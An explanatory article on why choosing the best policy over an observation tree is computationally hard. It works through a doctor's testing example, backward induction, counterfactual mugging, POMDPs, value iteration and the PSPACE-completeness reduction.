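# Why choosing the best policy over an observation tree is computationally intractable

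## Observation trees, policies and the search for the best one

In sequential decision theory, a policy is a rule that fixes in advance what an agent will do after every sequence of observations it might receive. Before the first observation arrives, the agent can compare all the policies and pick the one with the highest expected utility. The list of policies is finite, but its length grows doubly exponentially with the number of observations. Sometimes an algorithm can find the best policy without going through the list. In other cases there are proofs, or at least strong evidence, that no fast algorithm exists. Much depends on how the world responds to the agent and how compact a description of the problem the algorithm is given.

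### A doctor with a daily test

A doctor looks after one patient for a fixed number of days. Each morning she either treats or waits, and each evening a test comes back positive or negative. The set of observations is O = {+, −}, the set of actions is A = {treat, wait}, and the number of days is the horizon, n. A history is the sequence of test results so far. It is empty (written ∅) on the first morning and might be +− on the third.

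The histories form the observation tree. For n = 2, it starts at the root ∅, where the doctor has seen no test. The root branches to + and −, then + branches to ++ and +−, and − branches to −+ and −−. The two days are over at the last four nodes, so the doctor acts only at the three nodes ∅, + and −.

A policy π assigns an action π(h) to every history h before the horizon. For a small tree, it is a lookup table. The table below shows one full policy for the two days, with invented probabilities for how the patient responds.

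| History | Action under the policy | Chance of a negative test next, if she treats | Chance of a negative test next, if she waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | wait | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| + | treat | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| − | wait | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The policy includes an entry for + even if the first test comes back negative and the doctor never uses that entry. A fixed schedule such as "wait, then treat" has no unused entries, and it cannot respond to the test.

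A utility function U assigns a number to each completed history. Suppose it is 1 if the last test is negative and 0 otherwise. (If treatment itself had a cost, the history would have to include the actions as well.) The expected utility of a policy is then a weighted sum over the leaves of the tree:

EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) · U(h), with h running over all histories of length n.

Under the policy in the table, the first test is equally likely to be positive or negative. After a positive test the doctor treats, so the history +− has probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. After a negative test she waits, so −− has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The expected utility is 0.35 + 0.45 = 0.80. If she changes the first entry to "treat" and keeps the rest, the expected utility rises to 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.82, so the policy in the table is not the best one. A policy is globally optimal if its expected utility,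 calculated before any observation, is at least as high as that of every other policy. Game theorists call this *ex ante* optimality.

### What the next observation can depend on

That calculation assumed that the chance of a negative second test depended on the first test's result and on what the doctor had actually done, but not on what she would have done if the first test had come out the other way.

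To allow for both possibilities, write the environment as a function e that takes a policy and a history and returns a probability distribution over the next observation:

e : Π × O^{<n} → Δ(O)

Here Π is the set of all policies, O^{<n} the set of histories shorter than n, and Δ(O) the set of probability distributions over observations. The probability of a completed history is the product of the probabilities along its path. For two days, this is P(o₁o₂ | π) = e(π, ∅)(o₁) · e(π, o₁)(o₂).

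An environment is ordinary if e(π, h) depends on the policy only through the actions it assigns on the path from the root to h, including h. Two policies that agree at ∅ and at + then face the same chances after +, whatever they assign at −. Most of the planning literature assumes that environments are ordinary. In a small example from *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), an agent moves east or west along a row of four cells, and each step succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. The only thing about the agent that affects these probabilities is the step it takes.

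In a policy-dependent environment, what happens at one history can depend on what the agent would do at others. For example, the laboratory might read the doctor's protocol and report borderline samples as positive only if the protocol assigns "treat" after a positive test. The chance of a positive result on the first evening would then depend on the protocol's entry for +, a node the doctor has not reached and may never reach.

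The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A highly reliable predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 10 dollars. On heads, it gives the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. In the notation above, e(π, heads) assigns probability 1 to "receive 100" if π(tails) = pay, and to "receive nothing" if π(tails) = refuse. The payoff on heads therefore depends on the policy's entry for tails, not on any action taken on heads. The policy that pays has an expected value of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = 45 dollars, and the policy that refuses has an expected value of 0.

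Vladimir Nesov's original post, *Counterfactual Mugging*, has larger stakes (100 dollars against 10,000, for an expected gain of 4,950), and the agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed tails. By then it is too late to sign a contract, and paying brings the agent nothing. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, agents refuse to pay if they follow causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, or evidential decision theory, which treats the action as evidence about the world. Agents that follow updateless decision theory pay, because they choose as they would have wanted to before the toss.

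The figure of 45 dollars depends on the agent's prior, the probabilities it holds before it observes anything, and so does which policy is best. Commenters under Nesov's post imagined an opposite predictor, who rewards people for being the sort who would refuse Omega. One of them calculated that when the prize is ten times the payment, as it is here, paying is the better policy only if the chance of meeting the opposite predictor is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent.

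### Who wants a whole policy

Planners want a policy because actions can go wrong. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building that sometimes fails to move when it means to, and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. A fixed sequence of moves would rarely run as intended, so they define a plan as a mapping from situations to actions that covers whatever may happen. They draw it as a policy tree. The top node holds the first action, and each possible observation leads to a node one level down that holds the next action. The doctor's table is a policy tree with three nodes.

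Game theorists are interested in players who cannot carry all of their information from one decision to the next. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommendation system that runs on many phones, where each copy has to act for a day without contact with the others. If every copy shows its user the same content, the operator learns very little. The copies need a joint plan, and since no copy can tell which one it is, the plan has to include random choice. A strategy in the paper therefore assigns a probability distribution over actions to each information set, which is a group of nodes that the player cannot tell apart.

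Decision theorists worry instead that others may predict an agent's choices. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a researcher who can predict a wealthy trading program and threatens it with a computer virus. If the virus runs, both sides lose at least 150 million dollars, but it stays inactive if the program wires the researcher 100 million. The researcher releases the virus only when quite sure that the program will pay. A program that decides after seeing the virus will pay, because that is the smaller loss, so the researcher targets it and leaves alone a program whose policy is to refuse. The paper also argues that an agent that selects whole policies can always choose one that conditions on its observations, whereas an agent that conditions on its observations cannot always act as the best policy requires.

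This seems right, but it shows only that the best policy does at least as well by the prior. It does not settle whether an agent that has already seen tails has reason to follow that policy, and it leaves out the computation needed to find it. McAllister's formal statement of updateless decision theory, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, makes that computation explicit. In the later version of the theory, UDT 1.1, the algorithm computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before it receives any input. It then keeps the best mapping and looks up its answers there. This defines the right answer very cleanly, but carrying it out again requires going through the full list of policies.

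### What "hard" means

Leonard Savage, who laid the foundations of Bayesian decision theory, doubted that people could always decide everything in advance, and he reserved the theory for what he called small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the idea with two proverbs Savage used. In a small world it is always feasible to look before you leap, while in a large world there are bridges you cannot cross until you come to them. According to *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017), Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world. Complexity theory gives one way to define "feasible" precisely.

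Complexity theory works mostly with yes-or-no questions, so the search for the best policy becomes the question of whether any policy has expected utility at least t. This change loses little because, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, anyone with a fast method for the yes-or-no version can find the optimal value by binary search on t.

A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that is at most a polynomial in the length of the input, such as N² for an input of N symbols. Problems in P are usually called tractable and those outside it intractable, although this distinction is crude because an algorithm that takes N⁵⁰ steps also qualifies.

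NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Checking one assignment is quick, but k variables have 2ᵏ assignments. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists, so an NP-completeness result is very strong evidence that a problem is difficult, but not a proof.

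PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, in the sense that every problem in PSPACE can be efficiently translated into any of them. The standard example is deciding whether a logical formula is true when "there is" and "for every" alternate in front of it, as in "there is an x such that for every y there is a z", and so on. Choosing a policy has a similar structure, because there must be an action such that, whatever the test result, there is a next action that keeps the patient on course. Proving that the answer is "yes" may require writing out a response to every case, and such a proof can be exponentially long. Most researchers expect PSPACE-complete problems to be harder than anything in NP, though this too is unproven.

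Policies that choose at random call for another complexity class. Suppose the doctor cannot remember whether it is the first day or the second, and wants to treat exactly once. If she treats with probability p each morning, she succeeds with probability 2p(1 − p). The unknown is now a real number, and the quantity to maximise is a polynomial. The existential theory of the reals, written ∃ℝ, covers problems of this kind, which ask whether any real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities. A problem is complete for ∃ℝ if it lies in the class and every other problem in the class translates into it. One example, from *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020), is whether a single player with imperfect recall has a strategy with positive expected payoff. Such problems are difficult to place in NP because the best probabilities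 can be irrational, so there may be no short way to write the solution down. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) puts ∃ℝ between NP and PSPACE. Researchers cannot yet rule out that ∃ℝ equals NP, but most think this unlikely.

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly, even with unlimited time and memory. A small change can make a decidable problem undecidable. For example, whether a polynomial equation has a solution is decidable over the real numbers but undecidable over the whole numbers. The search for the best deterministic policy is decidable when the horizon is fixed, there are finitely many observations and actions, and the chances are given as fractions, because an algorithm can check every policy in finite time. It can become undecidable when the horizon has no limit.

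All of these classes are defined by how effort grows with the length of the problem's description, and the same problem can have descriptions of very different lengths. Tewolde and colleagues use the game tree, written out node by node, as the description. Relative to the size of that tree, a player with perfect recall, who never forgets what it observed or did, can find an optimal strategy in polynomial time. If the doctor's course runs for 30 days, with probabilities that depend only on the latest test and the day's action, the observation tree has 2³¹ − 1 nodes, a little over two billion. The six probabilities in the table above, plus the number 30, describe the same problem in a few lines. An algorithm that visits every node once is fast relative to the size of the tree but exponentially slow relative to the length of the shorter description.

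In general, describing a policy-dependent environment requires a separate distribution for every pair of a policy and a history. Two days of tests give 8 policies and 3 histories, so the description needs 24 distributions instead of six probabilities. Even checking every policy one by one then takes time polynomial in the length of the description, because the description is as long as the list of policies.

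## How many policies there are, and how backward induction avoids listing them

The doctor's two-day course has 8 policies because she has two actions at each of three histories. The general count follows from the shape of the observation tree. Write |O| for the number of possible observations and |A| for the number of actions. The tree has one history of length 0, |O| histories of length 1, |O|² of length 2, and so on, and the agent acts at every history shorter than n. The number of histories at which it acts is therefore

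N = 1 + |O| + |O|² + … + |O|^(n−1) = (|O|^n − 1)/(|O| − 1).

A deterministic policy picks one action at each of these N histories, and every combination of picks is a different policy, so there are |A|^N policies. In the doctor's problem, each test has two possible results and there are two actions, so N = 2ⁿ − 1 and there are 2^N policies. The last column of the table assumes a computer that evaluates a billion policies a second.

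| Days (n) | Histories at which she acts (N) | Policies | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 billionths of a second |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 128 billionths of a second |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | 33 millionths of a second |
| 5 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 | 2.1 seconds |
| 6 | 63 | about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 292 years |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9.0 × 10³⁰⁷ | about 3 × 10²⁹¹ years |

Going through every policy takes two seconds for five days and almost three centuries for six. The jump follows from how Kaelbling and colleagues build their policy trees. A tree for n steps consists of a first action and, for each possible observation, a tree for the remaining n − 1 steps. If P(n) is the number of trees with n steps, then P(n) = |A| · P(n − 1)^|O|. With two actions and two test results, each extra day squares the number of policies and then doubles it, so 8 policies become 2 × 8² = 128, and 128 become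 2 × 128² = 32,768.

Adding days, test results or treatments increases the number of policies, but at very different rates. The five-day course has 2.1 billion policies, and a sixth day raises the number to 9.2 × 10¹⁸. If the course stays at five days but the test can also come back "unclear", there are 121 histories at which to act and 2¹²¹ policies, about 2.7 × 10³⁶. With the original test and the option to refer the patient to a specialist, the five-day course has 3³¹ policies, about 6.2 × 10¹⁴.

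On a fixed tree, the number of policies, |A|^N, grows as the Nth power of the number of actions. The exponent N depends on the number of possible observations, |O|. If a hospital keeps adding possible results to a five-day course, N grows roughly like |O|⁴. If it instead keeps adding days to a course with two possible results, N roughly doubles with each day, so the number of policies grows doubly exponentially in the number of days.

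The obvious algorithm evaluates every policy and keeps the best. Evaluating one policy means summing over as many as |O|ⁿ completed histories. If this takes time T(n), the whole search takes roughly

|A|^(|O|ⁿ) · T(n),

where the exponent rounds N up. For the five-day course, that means 32 terms for each of 2.1 billion policies, or about 69 billion terms.

Including randomised policies would make the list infinite, but an agent that remembers everything can ignore them. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gives the standard argument for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent sees only noisy signs of a hidden state. The agent can make all of a randomised policy's random draws at the start, which leaves a deterministic policy to follow. The randomised policy's expected utility is therefore an average over deterministic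 policies, at least one of which does as well as the average.

### Working back from the last day

A problem can have a huge number of candidate solutions without being hard. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, but a child can sort one in a few minutes because each comparison rules out an enormous number of orders at once. Backward induction likewise rules out many policies at once.

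Suppose the drug in the doctor's example loses strength after the first dose. If she treats on the first day and the test is positive anyway, a second dose brings a negative test with probability 0.4, compared with 0.7 for a first dose. All the other probabilities stay the same. Her action on the first day now matters on the second, so the history has to include it. She might face any of four situations on the second morning.

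| First day | Chance of a negative test if she treats | Chance of a negative test if she waits | Better action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, then + | 0.4 | 0.2 | treat | 0.4 |
| Treated, then − | 0.8 | 0.9 | wait | 0.9 |
| Waited, then + | 0.7 | 0.2 | treat | 0.7 |
| Waited, then − | 0.8 | 0.9 | wait | 0.9 |

The last column gives the highest expected utility she can still get from each point. Utility is still 1 or 0, so this is also a probability. From now on she needs only these four numbers, not the details of the second day.

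She then compares her options for the first morning. If she treats, the first test is negative with probability 0.6, so treating is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. If she waits, the test is negative with probability 0.5, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80, and she chooses to wait. Someone who looked only at the first test would have treated, since 0.6 is more than 0.5, but that would use up the drug's best dose before knowing whether the patient needs it.

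Following the best actions down the tree gives the optimal policy, which is to wait on the first day, then treat after a positive test and wait after a negative one. Comparing all eight policies confirms that this one is best. The four that start with treatment have expected utilities of 0.56, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.70, and the four that start with waiting have 0.50, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.80.

The general rule is short. Let h be a history that includes the agent's own actions. For a completed history, V(h) = U(h). For any other,

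V(h) = max over a of Σ P(o | h, a) · V(h, a, o), with o running over all observations.

The algorithm computes V from the leaves to the root and records the best action at each node. The value at the root is the expected utility of a globally optimal policy.

Backward induction saves work by treating the branches separately. In the five-day course, once the first day's action is fixed, there are 32,768 ways to continue after a positive test and another 32,768 after a negative one. A full list of policies includes every pairing of the two, which comes to more than a billion. But the best continuation after a positive test doesn't depend on what she plans to do after a negative one, so she can search each side separately and consider at most 65,536 continuations. Backward induction reduces the work further by splitting each side again on every following day, until each remaining problem is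 a choice between two actions.

The work is then proportional to the size of the tree of actions and observations, which has (|A||O|)ⁿ paths from the root to a leaf. A five-day course has 4⁵ = 1,024 paths and 341 nodes at which the doctor compares two actions, compared with 2.1 billion policies. A ten-day course has about a million paths. Policies are fewer than paths in a two-day course (8 policies and 16 paths), but already outnumber them in a three-day course (128 policies and 64 paths).

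### Why entries chosen one at a time make the best table

Choosing the best option separately at each decision point produces the best policy overall because of a simple fact about maxima and averages. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) gives an example in which a walker in the Lake District can take a waterproof or leave it at home. With the waterproof, the walk is worth 10 in the rain and 15 in dry weather. Without it, the values are 5 and 20. The walker can also buy a newspaper with a weather forecast, at a cost of 1.

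Huntley and Troffaes do not need probabilities, but suppose rain has probability ½ and the forecast is always right. Without the newspaper, the walker must make the same choice whatever the weather, and either choice is worth 12.5 on average. With the newspaper, the walker can get 10 on wet days and 20 on dry days, for an average of 15, or 14 after paying for the paper.

Write x for the forecast, y for the action and f(x, y) for the resulting utility. A fixed action gives at most max over y of E[f(x, y)], which is 12.5 here. An action chosen after seeing x gives E[max over y of f(x, y)], which is 15. The second quantity can never be smaller than the first. A walker who has to decide everything the night before can still get the full 15, by writing down a table g that assigns an action to each forecast. In general,

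max over g of E[f(x, g(x))] = E[max over y of f(x, y)].

For any table g the walker uses, f(x, g(x)) is at most max over y of f(x, y) for each forecast x, so no table can have a higher average than the right-hand side. The table that lists the best action for each x reaches this bound. With k possible forecasts there are |A|ᵏ tables, but finding the best one takes only k separate choices.

This argument works only if the distribution of x is the same whichever table the walker chooses. Suppose that writing "leave the waterproof" next to "dry" made rain more likely. Changing that entry would then also change the weight on the other entry, so choosing the best entry for each forecast separately might produce a poor table.

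At first sight the doctor's problem breaks this rule, since treatment changes the chances for the next test. But backward induction compares today's actions only at the end of each step. For each action it holds that action fixed, and the distribution of the next test is then fixed too. The exchange of maximum and expectation applies to everything that follows the test. Repeating the step from the last day to the first gives the best expected utility as an alternating formula:

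max over a₁ of E[ max over a₂ of E[ … max over aₙ of E[U] … ] ],

where each expectation is over the next observation, given everything so far.

Dommel and Pichler (2021), in *Foundations of Multistage Stochastic Programming*, study the same alternation for problems in fields such as finance and energy management, where the planner usually minimises a cost. They focus on observations that vary continuously, like a price or a temperature. Any exact sequence of such observations has probability zero, so "the value after this history" must be defined carefully, and they devote much of the paper to proving that suitable value functions exist. This difficulty does not arise on a finite tree where every branch has positive probability.

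Dommel and Pichler also give a condition on the policies, which matters for finite trees as well. They call a set of decision rules decomposable if, given any two rules in the set, the planner may follow one for some observations and the other for the rest. Without this freedom, the average of the best responses is only an upper limit, which the permitted rules may not reach.

For the doctor, decomposability means that she can fill in each entry of her table independently of the others. A hospital rule that a protocol may contain the word "treat" only once would break this independence, because using "treat" on one branch would rule it out on every other. A limit on the number of doses the patient actually receives is much easier to handle. The history records the doses already given, so backward induction can leave out "treat" at the nodes where the limit has been reached.

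### What has to hold

The agent must have perfect recall. In *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025) say that a player has perfect recall if any two paths to the same information set go through the same earlier information sets of that player, in the same order, and the player takes the same action at each.

The doctor's memory of her past actions matters when something is hidden from her. Suppose she cannot see whether the infection is bacterial or viral. After one dose and a positive test, she is at one of two nodes, one for each kind of infection, and has to choose a single action for both. She weighs the nodes by their probabilities. Her past actions are the same on the way to both nodes, so they contribute the same factor to each probability. That factor cancels, so the relative weights depend only on chance. She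 can therefore work out the best action here without knowing what her policy prescribes on other branches. If she could forget her past actions, two paths with different past actions might meet in one information set, and the factor would no longer cancel.

Perfect recall also guarantees that the calculation has a starting point, because the player's information sets then form a forest (a collection of trees), as Li and colleagues note. The algorithm works upwards from the last sets, so it has already computed every value it needs.

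Backward induction requires an environment that is ordinary rather than policy-dependent. In a policy-dependent environment, such as counterfactual mugging, the policy's entry for one history can change the probabilities at another, so the doctor can no longer find the best action on each branch separately. Huntley and Troffaes make a stronger assumption, act-state independence, which means that the agent's decisions do not affect how it assesses the uncertain events. This assumption suits the walker, whose waterproof does not affect the rain. The doctor needs only the weaker condition, because backward induction uses a separate set of probabilities for each action.

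Backward induction also requires the objective to be expected utility, or something that behaves like it. In an ordinary environment, once the doctor has fixed her first action, expected utility is a sum of two terms, one for the branch after a positive test and one for the branch after a negative test. Raising the expected utility within one branch raises the total by that amount times the probability of reaching the branch. An objective such as "keep the spread of outcomes small" cannot be split this way, because an outcome's distance from the average also depends on the outcomes in the other branch.

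Huntley and Troffaes work out how much of this is necessary. They consider any rule that picks acceptable options from a set, with or without probabilities and utilities, and compare applying it to the full list of policies with applying it locally at each node. They call a rule's solutions subtree perfect if the best policies for the whole tree, restricted to a subtree they can reach, are exactly the best policies for that subtree on its own.

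They prove that when the rule chooses from the full list, this holds if and only if the rule has three properties. The two main properties are that the rule ranks all options in a single order, with ties allowed, and that when two plans differ only in what they do after some event, the choice between them does not depend on what would happen if the event did not occur. The third, more technical property is that if two options give the same results throughout an event, then given that event the rule cannot accept one and reject the other. Maximising expected utility satisfies all three as long as every branch has a positive probability.

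Huntley and Troffaes find that subtree perfectness is enough for backward induction to work, but that backward induction also works for some rules that lack it, including some that leave certain options unranked. Requiring expected utility is therefore sufficient, but somewhat stricter than necessary.

### Fast in the size of the tree

*The complexity of two-person zero-sum games in extensive form* (Koller and Megiddo, 1992) is the standard reference for how quickly this computation can run. Koller and Megiddo study games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and look for the strategy that guarantees a player the highest payoff whatever the opponent does. They give an algorithm that finds such a strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree when the game has perfect recall. They also show that with imperfect recall, even deciding whether a player can guarantee a certain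 payoff is NP-hard.

Tewolde and colleagues point out that the polynomial-time result for a single player follows from this, since a game with no opponent is a special case. The single-player problem is also easier. According to Li and colleagues, the 1992 paper also shows that a player with perfect recall can compute the best reply to a fixed opponent in time linear in the size of the tree. The doctor faces the same problem, because a fixed opponent's moves are no different from chance.

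A fast linear-programming technique due to Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel also avoids listing all the strategies in a game. The strategies it finds are not always sequentially rational, which means they can contain poor moves at points a player reaches only after someone has made a mistake. Miltersen and Sørensen change the linear programs to remove this defect.

A globally optimal policy can have the same flaw. If the first test were certain to be negative, the action the doctor's policy lists for a positive test would not affect her expected utility, so "wait" would do as well there as "treat". Backward induction still picks the better action at nodes with zero probability, provided the model supplies probabilities for what would follow.

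The size of the tree is still a problem. Dommel and Pichler warn that the work grows exponentially with the branching, and advise against going through the outcomes one by one in problems with many stages. For a 30-day course, the tree of actions and observations has 4³⁰ paths, about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. A computer that handles a billion paths a second would take 36 years, which is far better than doubly exponential time but still too long for treating a patient.

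Any algorithm that produces the complete policy table takes exponential time, however it finds the entries, because the size of the table grows exponentially with the number of days. The doctor's table for 30 days has about 1.07 billion entries, which take up 134 megabytes at one bit each. For 60 days, the table needs 144 petabytes. An efficient planner needs a shorter way to write the policy down, or has to leave most of it unwritten.

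Sometimes the calculation is easy to shorten. With the original drug, which keeps its strength, if each day's chances depend only on the latest test and that day's action, then all histories that end in the same test on the same morning have the same value. On the last morning, the best the doctor can do is 0.7 after a positive test and 0.9 after a negative one. One morning earlier, treating after a positive test is worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, and waiting after a negative test is worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.88. The other action is worse in both cases. A 30-day course therefore takes 59 comparisons, one on the first morning and two on each of the other 29. If the drug weakens after the first dose, the doctor also has to keep track of whether she has used it, which raises the total to 117.

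Here the latest test serves as a fully observed state, which contains everything about the present that affects the future. Such a problem is called a Markov decision process. Dobson and colleagues state that solving one takes on the order of K⁴ steps when the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon are all at most K, because the algorithm averages over up to K possible next states for each combination of time step, state and action. The best policy can depend on only the current state and the time, so it fits in a table of at most K² entries, which is quick to compute and small enough to store.

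When the state is hidden, the latest observation is usually not enough to choose the best action. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent stands in front of two doors, one with a tiger behind it and one with a reward. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives +10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85 per cent of the time. With three actions and two sounds, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 policies for three steps.

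Suppose the agent has listened twice and the second sound came from the left. If the first did too, the tiger is on the left with a probability of about 97 per cent, and opening the right-hand door has an expected value of 6.7. If the first sound came from the right, the two cancel out and opening either door has an expected value of −45, so the agent should listen again. The best action therefore depends on the earlier sound as well as the latest one. In general, a policy may need the whole history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon, even when the description of the problem fits on a page.

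## Why a short description of the world does not make the choice easy

The tiger problem takes four numbers to describe: three rewards and the 85 per cent accuracy of the agent's hearing. With three actions and two sounds possible at each step, its tree of actions and observations has 6³⁰ paths over 30 steps, or about 2.2 × 10²³. The description stays short because it gives the rules for one step, while the tree contains every possible sequence of 30 steps.

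### Beliefs in place of histories

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a description of this kind. Besides the horizon n, it consists of

- finite sets of hidden states S, actions A and observations O;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a moves the state from s to s′;
- P(o | s′, a), the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′;
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s;
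- b₀, the probability of each state at the start.

At each step the agent acts and earns a reward, the state changes, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. The agent's utility is the sum of its rewards.

The agent never sees the state, but it can work out how likely each state is. Its belief b is the probability distribution over hidden states given the history. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief b′:

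b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · Σ b(s) T(s, a, s′) / P(o | b, a), with s running over all states.

The sum is the predicted probability of each state after the action, the factor in front of it gives more weight to states that fit the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. In the tiger problem, the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. One sound from the left raises this to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.97.

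Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, shows that a POMDP is equivalent to a fully observed Markov decision process whose states are the beliefs. Two histories that lead to the same belief, with the same number of steps left, have the same value, so a planner needs to solve only one of them. Backward induction then takes the form

V_t(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(s) R(s, a) + Σ P(o | b, a) · V_{t−1}(b′) ],

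where t is the number of steps left, the first sum runs over states and the second over observations.

Sometimes this saves a lot of work. As long as the tiger stays where it is, the belief depends only on how many more sounds came from the left than from the right. Thirty sounds can form more than a billion different sequences, but these produce only 31 different beliefs.

This no longer works if we add one more number to the description, the probability that the tiger changes doors between sounds. Suppose it is 0.1, so that recent sounds count for more than old ones. The probability that the tiger is on the left is then 0.38 after "left, right" and 0.62 after "right, left". Histories with the same number of sounds from each side now generally lead to different beliefs. In the worst case, every history leads to a different belief, and the tree of beliefs is as large as the tree of histories.

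### Value iteration and its linear pieces

Value iteration, the standard exact method, computes V_t for all beliefs together rather than one at a time. There are infinitely many beliefs, but for a finite horizon V_t has a finite description.

Let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left. With one step to go, listening is worth −1, opening the right-hand door is worth 110p − 100, and opening the left-hand door is worth 10 − 110p. Each value is a straight line in p, and V₁ at each p is the highest of the three. The agent should listen when p is between 0.1 and 0.9, and otherwise open the door that is probably safe.

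The same holds for longer plans. A fixed policy tree has one expected utility if the tiger is on the left and another if it is on the right, and its value at p is the weighted average of the two. With two steps there are 27 policy trees, and so 27 lines. If opening a door restarts the game with the tiger behind a random door, five different lines are each the highest at some value of p, and all five belong to plans that start by listening.

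| What the agent does after listening once | Value if the tiger is on the left | Value if it is on the right | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the left-hand door whatever it hears | −101 | 9 | below 0.02 |
| Opens the left-hand door after a sound from the right, otherwise listens again | −16.85 | 7.35 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Listens again whatever it hears | −2 | −2 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| Opens the right-hand door after a sound from the left, otherwise listens again | 7.35 | −16.85 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
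| Opens the right-hand door whatever it hears | 9 | −101 | above 0.98 |

The algorithm can discard all the other lines, because at every belief, one of these is at least as good. To plan three steps, it combines each of the three first actions with one of the five surviving plans for each sound. That gives 3 × 5² = 75 candidates instead of 2,187.

In general, if L lines survive for t − 1 steps, there are |A| · L^|O| candidates for t steps. The same recursion produced the doubly exponential number of policy trees, but here the algorithm can prune after every step. (With more than two states, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents.) How much pruning helps depends on the problem. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) described a refined version, incremental pruning, as the best exact algorithm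 of the time, and noted that it still needs exponential time in the worst case.

### A formula disguised as a planning problem

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning with partially observed states over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, so better pruning is unlikely to remove the exponential worst case.

The theorem concerns POMDPs written out as tables of probabilities and rewards. A horizon of n steps usually adds n symbols to the length of the description, a convention that Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) follow in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*. If the horizon were written in digits instead, its length alone could make the problem hard, since "1,000,000" takes only seven digits to write. Even fully observed Markov decision processes then have no polynomial-time algorithm, as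 Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead*, citing earlier work by Balaji and colleagues.

The proof takes a formula in which "there is" and "for every" alternate and builds a POMDP from it. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "x or not y or z", and it is true only if all its clauses are true. In slightly simplified form, the POMDP works like this:

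1. The environment picks one clause at random and does not reveal it.
2. The variables then get their values in the order in which the formula introduces them. For a "for every" variable, the environment tosses a coin and shows the agent the result. For a "there is" variable, the agent's action sets the value.
3. At the end, the agent gets a reward of 1 if the hidden clause is true and 0 if it is false.

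If the quantified formula is true, some policy makes every clause true for every sequence of coin tosses, so the agent earns 1 whichever clause the environment picked. If the formula is false, then under every policy some sequence of tosses leaves at least one clause false. The environment may have picked that clause, so the expected reward is below 1. Deciding whether some policy has an expected utility of at least 1 is therefore the same as deciding whether the formula is true.

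Take the formula (x or y) and (not x or not y), which is true when x and y differ. Suppose a coin sets x, and the agent sees the result before it chooses y. The agent can always make the formula true by choosing the opposite of x. In logical terms, for every x there is a y that satisfies the formula.

If the agent has to choose y before the coin toss, its chance of success is at most 3/4. If it makes y true, the first clause is certain to be true, but the second is true only if x turns out false. Each clause is equally likely to be the hidden one, so the chance of success is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 3/4. Making y false gives the same result with the clauses swapped. No single y works for every x, so this version of the formula is false.

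The clause must be hidden from the agent. If the agent knew the clause, it could make y true for the first and false for the second, and would succeed every time even when choosing first. Because it does not know, it has to make choices that suit all the clauses at once.

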